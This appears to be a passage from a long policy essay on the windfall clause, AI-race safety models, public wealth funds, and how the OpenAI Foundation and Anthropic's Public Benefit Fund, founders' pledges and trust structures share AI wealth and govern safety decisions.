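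A payment of $971 billion would far exceed what any of those courts approved. The argument for allowing it is that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when it is signed, as it does with share options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that he later exercised for a gain of more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

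*The Windfall Clause* estimates the cost for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when world product is projected to be $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year, assumed to continue indefinitely. Discounting by 10% a year gives an expected cost in 2019 of about $650 million, only some 60% more than the largest corporate donor in the United States gave in 2015. This calculation multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual method divides by 1.1, which gives about $1.1 billion, or more than two and a half times that donor's gifts. Even at the higher figure, the promise looks affordable for a large technology company.

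Signing looks much less affordable under assumptions that an AI company's investors might make now. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of earning 2% of world product every year from 2036. At today's world product, the same calculation gives an expected cost of about $106 billion. That is hard to call a modest gift, so the legal argument weakens as the windfall becomes more likely.

OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, which should make a large promise easier to defend than it would be at Nvidia. Under Delaware practice, shareholders normally have three years to sue after a company signs such a promise, so they couldn't wait for the windfall and then object.

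Chinese law is more favourable to the clause in principle because it requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", although courts can't enforce that requirement. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that none of them is an expert on Chinese law.

### What a company gains by signing

A company that answers to investors would have to expect a net gain from signing. *The Windfall Clause* predicts that signing would bring goodwill from customers and make recruitment easier, since many AI researchers care how their employers behave. It cites one study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. These gains begin at signing, decades before any payments come due, if they ever do.

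A company might also fear that a government would tax or seize a sudden fortune. The Belgian mining company Union Minière made so much from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, but the governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. A company that signs a windfall clause in advance avoids this kind of bargaining under pressure, and governments in other countries would have a stake in its success.

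These benefits are real, but a company can easily get them more cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic already earn some goodwill from mission statements that don't commit them to pay anything. A clause is worth more than a mission statement only if employees, customers and governments notice the difference, and very few of them are likely to read the contract.

### Ways around the promise

A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong incentive to avoid paying, most obviously by moving its profits to a related company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earned them, so a company could not shelter profits in its subsidiaries, as many do to delay tax. Nor could it legally pay its profits to shareholders first, because dividends can come only out of what remains after its debts.

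The clause is harder to enforce when a signatory transfers its technology to another company. If it sells its most valuable model to an outsider for its full worth, the price counts as profit and the distributor gets its share. But the signatory could instead put the model into a new company and give the new shares to its existing shareholders. Nobody pays for the model, so there is no profit to count. The contract could forbid this or require every successor to sign too, but the distributor would still have to notice the transfer in time and show that an unfinished technology was going to be worth trillions.

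The company may also never declare the profit. It could spend its income on researchers and rented computing power, and pay nothing for as long as it kept growing. The spending may be useful and should produce larger profits later, when the clause would apply, so this isn't pure evasion. O'Keefe and colleagues want signatories to be able to reinvest without being penalized, but they leave the accounting rules for later work. Without those rules, the company would largely decide when the public gets paid.

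Shareholders can make money before the company declares a profit, because they can sell their shares as soon as other investors expect one. A founder could become a trillionaire while the company owed nothing under the clause. The clause could instead tie payments to the company's stock market value, which managers can't easily hold down without angering shareholders, but that could force the company to pay in a year when it had no profit. Alternatively, the company could pay in shares, issuing new ones to the distributor once profits or market value pass a set level.

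Payment in shares has its own loophole, which a former equity analyst described in the comments under *FHI Report*. Investors may refuse to fund a signatory unless their new shares are exempt from the clause. If three founders sign and then raise money several times on those terms, the clause might cover only about 1% of the company's shares by the time it lists on the stock market, and the company could buy those back. O'Keefe replied that the best option was probably to issue special low-ranking shares at signing, when they are worth very little, and hold them in trust, so that the distributor would already own them.

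Ownership also matters because the ordinary remedies for breach of contract are weak for this clause. Courts in England and similar legal systems usually award damages, a sum meant to put the injured side where it would have been had the contract been kept. If a company breaks the clause before its windfall arrives, the distributor must persuade a judge that the lost money was more than speculation. The judge may doubt that any company is about to earn over 1% of world product.

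A judge can also order a company to do what it promised. Courts usually refuse when money would be an adequate remedy, when the promise was a pure gift, or when the order would make the company break a deal with an innocent buyer. A company might therefore decide that breaking its promise is cheaper than keeping it. If it expects to owe $971 billion for a year and thinks there is only a 30% chance that a court would make it pay, breaking the promise saves it about $680 billion on average, before legal fees.

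Lawyers can improve the odds of enforcement when they draft the contract. The distributor could give something in return, such as publicising the company's contribution, so that the promise isn't a gift. Both sides could agree in advance on a panel of experts to value any loss. The company could promise a unique class of shares, because courts are more willing to order delivery of something that can't be bought elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the company could agree to pay the distributor's legal fees and give it access to any AI that would help the company in court. They accept that none of this guarantees that courts could control a company of that size, and note that the same problem affects every other law the company is supposed to obey.

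The clause may lead even a company that pays in full to invest less. The former analyst also gave the example of a project that returns 20% before tax. After corporate tax of about 25% and a 50% windfall payment, it returns 5%, which few investors would accept. The 50% rate applies only to profit above $12 trillion, and in the 20% bracket the project would return about 11%. O'Keefe conceded that the clause would discourage some innovation but argued that its benefits probably outweigh the loss. The objection is serious for a company near the upper brackets but almost irrelevant to any company now in business.

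### Who would spend the money

A body that received $971 billion a year would have more to spend than most governments. It would need protection from corruption and from its host country, and some claim to act for people who had not voted for it. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors of the money.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ specialists in fields such as public health and economics to find the projects that do the most good per dollar. Several managers from different countries would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. An outside party would have a contractual right to sue managers who misused the money.

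The Windfall Trust would hold the money for every living person, about 8.3 billion people, as equal beneficiaries. A company earning 1% of world product would pay $1.30 per person a year. A company earning 5% would pay about $117, roughly a tenth of a yearly income at the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day. The larger payment would matter a great deal to the poorest people and very little to most people in rich countries.

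An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to problems that governments already agree on, such as the UN's development goals. It could accept computing and models from the signatory instead of money. Accepting models would again raise the question of who may use them, which cash avoids.

A fund run by experts would probably achieve more per dollar than equal payments, because some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, seem to do more good than cash grants of the same cost. But equal payments are much easier to check and don't require anyone to trust the experts' judgement. The expert fund also has a more serious legitimacy problem, because the company that signs first would help choose who controls the money, and people in poor countries would have to accept the arrangement or go without.

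Taxes are the obvious alternative, since elected governments already know how to collect and spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, probably the United States or China. They don't regard the clause as a substitute for taxation, and suggest that a fair global tax should replace the clause. A company could still cite its clause when lobbying against a tax, and that may be one of the main reasons for signing.

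### Sharing the prize to slow the race

O'Keefe and his co-authors designed the clause to spread wealth, but it might also make AI development safer. A company that expects to lose everything if a rival develops advanced AI first has a reason to skip precautions. That reason is weaker if the winner has to give away most of its profits, because the company would lose less by coming second.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests this idea by adding a clause to an existing mathematical model of an AI race. Each company has a capability, which is how fast it could build a transformative system if it ignored safety, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. If there is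 a disaster, every company gets nothing. Otherwise the winner gets a prize worth 1, and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster.

Suppose one company leads by 0.1, both know it, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level s, its rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − 0.1. Winning this way is worth about s − 0.1 to the rival, and losing is worth 0.5 × s, so the rival gains by overtaking whenever s is above 0.2. The leader therefore chooses 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

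Now suppose the winner must donate 90% of the prize to causes that both companies value at 80 cents on the dollar. Winning is then worth 0.82, because the company keeps 0.1 and values the donation at 0.72. Losing is worth 0.77, because the loser values the donation just as much. The rival now gains too little from overtaking to cut its own safety, so the leader can choose complete safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.82.

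Bova and colleagues studied when companies would sign a windfall clause. In their standard case, two companies compete and neither yet knows which is ahead. Without a clause, their formula gives an average disaster risk of about 23%. Both companies gain by pledging the whole prize if they consider the donations at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. More competitors, or closer ones, make the race more dangerous, and companies will then accept donations to causes they like even less.

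Companies that learn their positions during the race usually still prefer having the clause to having none. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can be completely safe without the clause, because it would give money away and get nothing in return. A company is therefore most likely to refuse the clause once it has a large lead.

These results depend on a large pledge. When profit equals 5% of world product, O'Keefe's illustrative schedule takes about 16% of it. In the example with a lead of 0.1, a pledge of that size would raise the leader's safety only from 20% to about 23%. A clause modest enough for shareholders to accept might help the poor a fair amount but hardly improve safety.

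The model also assumes that the prize is something a company can give away. If the winner mainly wants power, or to be first for its own sake, donating the profits doesn't make losing more bearable. Everyone in the race also has to sign. Under the proposal, the clause would take effect only when all competitors have joined, so that no company puts itself at a disadvantage. In 2026 that would mean getting Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several Chinese developers to agree.

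Two newer models support the logic but show how much it depends on the terms. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of being beaten pushes companies to deploy a system too early, and that pressure disappears if rivals share the prize equally. But a windfall clause pays the public, so a losing company receives no money itself. A pact in which companies insured each other's shareholders would be closer to the model, but O'Keefe has warned that it might break antitrust law. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that replace workers with AI, and finds that if each company independently chooses how much profit to share with employees, its best choice is zero, whatever the others do. A promise that binds only when everybody makes it is meant to avoid this problem.

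Apart from this possible effect on safety, the clause eases the conflict between sharing AI and restricting it mainly because a company can keep its weights secret, admit only vetted users and still owe money to people who will never use its models. But O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause shares the profits from advanced AI while leaving control in private hands. If the danger of restriction is concentrated power, the payments do little to reduce that concentration and could even make it easier to defend.

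### No signatories

No AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. By 2019, O'Keefe had pitched the idea informally in a few places and received generally positive reactions. Among leading developers, OpenAI came closest with its cap on investors' returns, which it has since abandoned. The shares that OpenAI and Anthropic have set aside for the public don't depend on a profit threshold.

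The most likely explanation is that signing is no longer cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as their prospects became clearer, and AI developers now raise money by persuading investors that extraordinary profits are coming. A managing director can't easily tell investors that a windfall is likely while telling a court that promising to share it costs almost nothing. A nonprofit that took the name Windfall Trust now studies how to share AI's economic gains, but it needs companies or governments to supply the money.

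### Public wealth funds

By 2026 the debate had moved to funds that would own shares in AI companies on the public's behalf. Norway and Alaska already run public investment funds with oil money. A fund that owns shares doesn't need to wait for a windfall, because it gains as soon as the shares rise in value.

In April 2026 OpenAI called for a "public wealth fund" to give people a direct share of the gains from AI. According to 鲍's article *美国版“AI全民红利”？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's Sam Altman had raised the idea of government stakes with the Trump administration early in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters that he was interested in federal stakes in the leading AI developers and wanted to make the public their "partners". Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares under the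 proposed fund and that Anthropic was staying out.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a compulsory version the same week. His bill would make the top AI companies hand over 50% of their shares to a sovereign wealth fund. Like Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, he argues that AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, but his fund would pay benefits only to Americans. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values the portfolio at $7 trillion and objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that fund Norway's and Alaska's savings.

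The Sanders bill is unlikely to pass Congress, and the courts might treat it as a seizure that requires compensation. A smaller stake in exchange for public help would be easier to justify. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) proposes that companies give a public fund 1% to 5% of their equity if they receive major public research grants, computing or government contracts. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British member of parliament Liam Byrne calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help pay for AI infrastructure and share the wealth. South Korea's presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested a "citizen dividend" from AI companies' excess profits, which is closer to a compulsory windfall clause.

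The strongest objection is that ownership could distort safety decisions, because a government that owns half of a company loses money whenever it delays one of the company's models. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models. A government with trillions of dollars at stake might have hesitated, or might have acted sooner against a rival in which it owned nothing. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) argues that the Sanders plan would give the government both major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is more worried about the control, which he warns could lead to a system for monitoring and scoring citizens.

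Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want this entanglement as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply to such critics that public stakes also bring civic benefits. Shares without votes, held by a body independent of the regulators, would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would give the public no more say over the technology than a windfall clause would.

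A national fund also pays a narrower group than Bostrom's principle requires. If a $7 trillion fund could pay out 4% a year, each American would receive about $820, though the fund would have to sell shares to pay this if the AI companies reinvested all their profits and paid no dividends. People in other countries would receive nothing, including those whose governments can't make an American company hand over its shares.

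## What OpenAI and Anthropic have set aside for the public

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set aside shares for the public without a law requiring it. On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit held interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and a fund that Anthropic created in October 2026 holds shares worth more than $70 billion. Very little of this money has reached anyone yet. At both companies, the directors who oversee decisions about restricting models also have power over the money.

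### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, which could not pay for the computing power it wanted. In March 2019 it created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money and offer staff a share of the profits. The nonprofit controlled the company, and contracts capped how much anyone could earn from it. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to negotiate lower caps with later investors. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

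Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If their share of the profits would otherwise have been $5 billion, the remaining $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

The cap resembled a windfall clause with a single bracket and a rate of 100%, whereas the highest rate in O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule is 50%. The nonprofit would get nothing until investors had received their full multiples, and every further dollar after that. The threshold also depended on how much money investors had put in, so each new funding round raised it. Under later terms the caps would reportedly have risen by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a limit of 100 times the investment into about 620 times after ten years.

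By 2025 OpenAI was raising tens of billions of dollars at a time, and new investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led that year's largest round, could cut its contribution if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. Altman told staff in May that the profit caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did in a world of many strong competitors. Competition does hold down any one company's profits, but investors would have lost nothing by keeping caps that were never going to matter. Their insistence on ordinary shares suggests they thought the caps might one day cost them money.

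### What replaced the cap

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26% of the company, a stake that *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued at about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if OpenAI's value reaches a milestone, which the company has described as a more than tenfold rise in its share price after 15 years.

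Whether the public gained from this exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. The table compares what the nonprofit would get under the caps and under a 26% stake. It assumes, for illustration, that the caps would have let all investors and staff together receive $600 billion, and it leaves out the right to further shares.

| Total that OpenAI ever pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
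|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $811 billion | $211 billion | $211 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received in an extreme outcome and got a large holding that it can start to spend now. The further shares would narrow the gap in the last row. Still, OpenAI designed the cap for a future in which AGI made it richer than any company in history, and that is the case in which the public gave up the most.

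The Foundation also kept the legal power to appoint the company's directors (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). OpenAI had earlier explored structures that would have weakened or ended the nonprofit's control, but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. However, when the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and Taylor chaired both. To remove company directors who put sales ahead of the mission, the Foundation's directors would mostly have to dismiss themselves.

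### What the Foundation has given away

The OpenAI Foundation's tax return for 2025 became public in early December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.025% of its holdings.

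The rate is unfairly low in one respect, because the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months. Nearly all the grants came in a single round of $40.5 million in December. But OpenAI's nonprofit had been no more generous before, reporting $7.6 million in grants in its tax return for 2024.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving rose sharply in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that an advisory board including the labour leader Dolores Huerta had recommended a significant increase in the nonprofit's resources. In March the Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By December it had approved about $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. That puts it roughly on schedule to spend about 0.6% of its holdings over the year.

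The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its name for work to reduce AI's risks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) notes that the Foundation hasn't said how quickly it will spend the money. At $1 billion a year, spending it all would take 25 years.

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation doesn't appear to be a private foundation, so it probably isn't covered by the US rule that private foundations pay out roughly 5% of the value of their investments each year. It files Form 990, the return that public charities use, not the 990-PF that private foundations file. Mentat's *A $130B nonprofit that gave away $7.5M* also reports that no minimum payout applies to it. A 5% payout on $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion, which is about 200 times what the foundation gave in 2025 and eight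 times what it approved in 2026.

Because the OpenAI Foundation is classified as a public charity, it can keep control of a very large company and has no legal duty to spend at any particular rate. A private foundation and its insiders generally can't hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares between them, so a private foundation would have struggled to keep a controlling 26% stake.

The OpenAI Foundation has a practical reason for going slowly. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so the Foundation can raise cash from them only when it finds a private buyer. A stock market listing would remove most of that difficulty. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, and Inside Philanthropy (2026) calls it unusual for a charity to steer a company through a public offering.

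### Anthropic's fund, matching scheme and pledges

Anthropic promises money through a company fund, a scheme that matches employees' donations, and its founders' personal pledges. These promises are closer to having a market price than OpenAI's, because Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026.

Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund on 18 October. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company has put 846.8 million shares into the fund, about 5% of all the shares it had issued or promised by the end of June. They were worth about $70 billion at the November offering price of $83, and $74 billion a few days later.

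In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says its board may also add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. That baseline is reportedly the offering price, so the first addition could come at $124.50 a share. The fund's original shares would then be worth about $105 billion and the new ones about $42 billion. A 50% rise in the share price could therefore more than double the fund's value, but the board doesn't have to add anything.

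The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) rather than a charity. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between, for example, large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

The drawback of this flexibility is that nobody outside Anthropic owns the shares yet, because they have moved to an LLC that the company owns outright. Anthropic hasn't announced when payments will begin. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had named neither the people who would oversee the fund nor any recipients. The company has promised to publish more about the fund's governance and valuation milestones.

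Employees' gifts are closer to reaching charities. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the matching scheme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares, at a share price of $95. That averages 2.3 matching shares per pledged share, so about two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the three-for-one match.

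Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some gifts will go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a charity. The donor recommends grants from the account and can't take the money back, but there is no yearly payout requirement, so working charities may wait a long time for the money.

The founders' pledge is the largest single promise and the weakest legally. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). They have pledged 80% of these, worth about $112 billion at the offering price, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Amodei has argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and that extreme concentration of wealth could "break society".

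In its filing for the share sale, however, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. The founders also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering. If they give through private foundations, the 5% rule would require about $5.6 billion a year on $112 billion, but the rule wouldn't apply if they use donor-advised funds.

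The company's headline figure doesn't show these differences. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports the company's statement that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. Pledges by the seven founders account for about eight of those 20 percentage points, so about two fifths of the total depends on the founders keeping them.

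Anthropic has also promised smaller sums outside the fund. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help the organizations use AI. Claude Corps isn't purely a gift, because it also introduces charities to Anthropic's product. In November Anthropic pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank and a winter shelter.

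### Who controls Anthropic's money

Anthropic owns the fund, so the company's board controls it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes who chooses the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial claim on the company's profits, elects four. Shareholders elect the other three, but the seven founders can fill those seats themselves because their LLC holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote.

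Public investors share the remaining 49.9%. Anthropic warns in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The fund's shares carry no votes on ordinary matters, so the public it is supposed to benefit gets no say in the company through it.

A founder who keeps just 2% of the shares they held at the time of the offering still helps decide how the special share votes, so the founders can honour the 80% pledge in full without losing control. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the special share disappears only once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, it follows the public's votes.

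The trust has four members and one empty seat. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees choose their own successors and may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, which makes them better placed than the founders to restrict a profitable product.

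The trust's power has grown since Anthropic created it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a design in which the trust could at first elect one of five directors and would later elect a majority. The design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that.

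The trustees have a good claim to independence, but the public didn't choose them. That is also true of the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

### How these promises compare with a windfall clause

O'Keefe and colleagues' windfall clause would create a debt, while OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly created pools of shares. The table compares them.

| Promise | When money is due | Can the giver take it back? | Who decides on its use | If the company makes no profit |
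|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Each year that profits pass a threshold | Only by breaking a contract | The distributor named in the contract | Nothing is due |
| OpenAI Foundation | No date or yearly minimum | No, the Foundation owns the shares | The Foundation's directors | The shares may still have value |
| Anthropic's fund | No date or yearly minimum | Anthropic still owns the fund | Anthropic's board | The shares may still have value |
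| Anthropic employees' gifts | No payout date | Not once a charity has the shares | The employee, or the charity holding the shares | The shares may still have value |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | No date | Yes | Each founder | The shares may still have value |

Shares have a clear advantage over a windfall clause when profits are small. Fortune reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, yet within weeks investors valued the fund's shares at $70 billion. A windfall clause would have produced nothing. But share prices depend on what investors expect, so if enthusiasm for AI collapsed, the fund could lose much of its value before it sold any shares.

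A stake can also be worth more than the clause when profits are large. Ignoring tax, a 5% stake carries a claim on 5% of profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative schedule takes a smaller share than that until a company's yearly profits reach about $1.5 trillion. A 26% stake, like the OpenAI Foundation's, is worth more until yearly profits reach about $16 trillion, so on size alone the Foundation has a better deal than the clause would give it in almost any plausible future.

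The clause creates a stronger obligation than either company's arrangement. If a signatory failed to pay, the distributor could sue for an amount that anyone could calculate from the contract. Nobody could bring a similar claim against Anthropic's fund if it made no grants for ten years. The OpenAI Foundation must legally use its assets for its charitable mission, and California's attorney general can enforce that duty, but keeping the shares and controlling the company can count as pursuing the mission. In both cases the public depends on directors choosing to spend.

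### When restricting a model shrinks the fund

A charity that holds one company's shares gets richer when that company sells more. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, saying that keeping equity and control lets the Foundation's capacity to give grow with the company's commercial success, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. But the Foundation also loses money when the company's value falls, as would a government that owned shares in an AI company. If OpenAI withheld a model and investors cut their valuation of the company by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $17 billion, some 400 times what it gave away in 2025. The same fall at Anthropic would cost the fund about $7 billion and the founders' pledges about $11 billion.

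Safeguards seem to reduce sales. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz mentions Fable's data retention rules among the company's difficulties, along with some unpopular models and a strong competitor from OpenAI.

A single restriction would probably be hard to see in the share price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, which cut the fund's paper value by about $20 billion. Directors who know the price moves this much in three days have little reason to release a dangerous model a month early for the fund's sake. A permanent restriction on a whole line of business, such as automated security testing, would be a harder decision.

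The loss to charity also depends on how much the fund spends. The OpenAI Foundation approved spending 0.6% of its holdings in 2026. At that rate, a $17 billion loss means about $100 million less for charity each year. At 5% a year, it would mean more than $800 million less. Directors therefore have more reason to protect the share price when a fund spends more, although higher spending is plainly better for the public.

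OpenAI's agreement with California should help, because it keeps stockholders' interests out of safety and security decisions. But a director could still argue that the company's mission favours releasing a model, because the Foundation's grants also serve that mission and a delay would leave less money for curing diseases. That argument should fail, since the Foundation is itself a stockholder, but it might tempt a director who sits on both boards.

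Anthropic's founders face a similar temptation. A founder who gives away 80% of their shares still wants a higher share price, and can pursue it with a clearer conscience than one who keeps them all. The founders' pledges make them less likely to release a dangerous model out of greed, but may make them more willing to release one for the good the money could do.

There is little precedent for how a public benefit corporation this large behaves under pressure from the stock market. The few others that are listed, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller, according to ABC News. The legal form does give directors some protection. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit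 corporation could have weighed that concern.

A fund can depend less on the company's sales by gradually selling its shares and buying a broad mix of other investments. The public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed would hold diversified, long-term assets. If a fund moved half its money out of the company, a 10% fall in the share price would cost it 5% of its value. But the public would also gain less if the company became as valuable as its founders hope, and these funds exist largely for that case. Selling would also take time. Anthropic's fund holds shares worth nearly as much as the $81.3 billion the company raised in its record public offering.

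### Whether the money pays for safety

Both companies can reply that commercial success also pays for safety. Anthropic has argued that effective safety research depends on building frontier models, which commercial success greatly helps to fund. This is plausible for interpretability and for tests of the newest models, because researchers need the models and a lot of computing power. The argument supports the company making money, but it doesn't show that a charitable fund should hold its shares.

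AI Resilience is one of the OpenAI Foundation's three priority programmes and shares the Foundation's $25 billion commitment with health research. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the programme. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He is a well-known alignment researcher who once led that work at OpenAI, so he should be able to judge whether a safety grant is worth making.

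The Foundation's best-known grants so far may be excellent uses of the money, but they don't make AI models harder to misuse. The $40.5 million round paid for AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity in local communities. The same programme gave another $9.5 million in June 2026 and planned a further $50 million for later in the year. In September the Foundation publicised work on public health data and on AI forecasts for small farmers.

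Anthropic's clearest examples come from its own budget. Its $4 million for open-source security organisations helps protect people from the abilities of its own models. In 2026 it also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The Public Benefit Fund's shares can't pay for political spending like this. Anthropic also keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company, because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It created the fund for other kinds of giving.

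The defence is therefore weak for Anthropic's fund as the company now describes it, and for the OpenAI Foundation it rests mostly on promises. Spending 1% of the Foundation's holdings on AI safety each year would come to about $1.7 billion, more than it approved for all its programmes in 2026.

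## What outsiders can check

Because Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has no payment date or minimum, nobody can show that it is late. An outsider can catch a company breaking a pledge only if the pledge contains:

- a quantity, such as a number of free requests a day or a share of profits
- a defined group of beneficiaries
- a date
- named exceptions, so that the company can't invent new ones when the promise becomes expensive
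- someone outside the company who can see the evidence
- a consequence for failure

Outsiders could check one condition in OpenAI's agreement with California. It gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to have a second director who doesn't also sit on the company's board, and Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026 met it seven weeks early. Another condition obliges the company to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit "reasonably requires", without specifying an amount. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff for overseeing the company, but this doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement.

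The drawback of a precise pledge is that the company knows the minimum it must do to comply. Even with Christiano, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by campaigners, judged that the Foundation had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent".

### A checkable version of "a personal AGI"

OpenAI's goal to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" specifies who would benefit but has none of the other five parts. In the same document, Altman and Pachocki do give a date for their research goal, saying they believe AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

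A checkable version of the promise might look like this, with purely illustrative numbers:

> From 1 January 2029, anyone aged 13 or over with an internet connection, in any country where US law lets OpenAI operate, can have 30 free exchanges a day. The model will score at least 80% as high as OpenAI's best public model on a test that an outside institute chooses. OpenAI may refuse to help with weapons or break-ins, and will publish a list of the categories it refuses. Every three months, an auditor will open accounts in 40 countries and publish the results. OpenAI will pay UNICEF $1 billion for each quarter in which it falls short.

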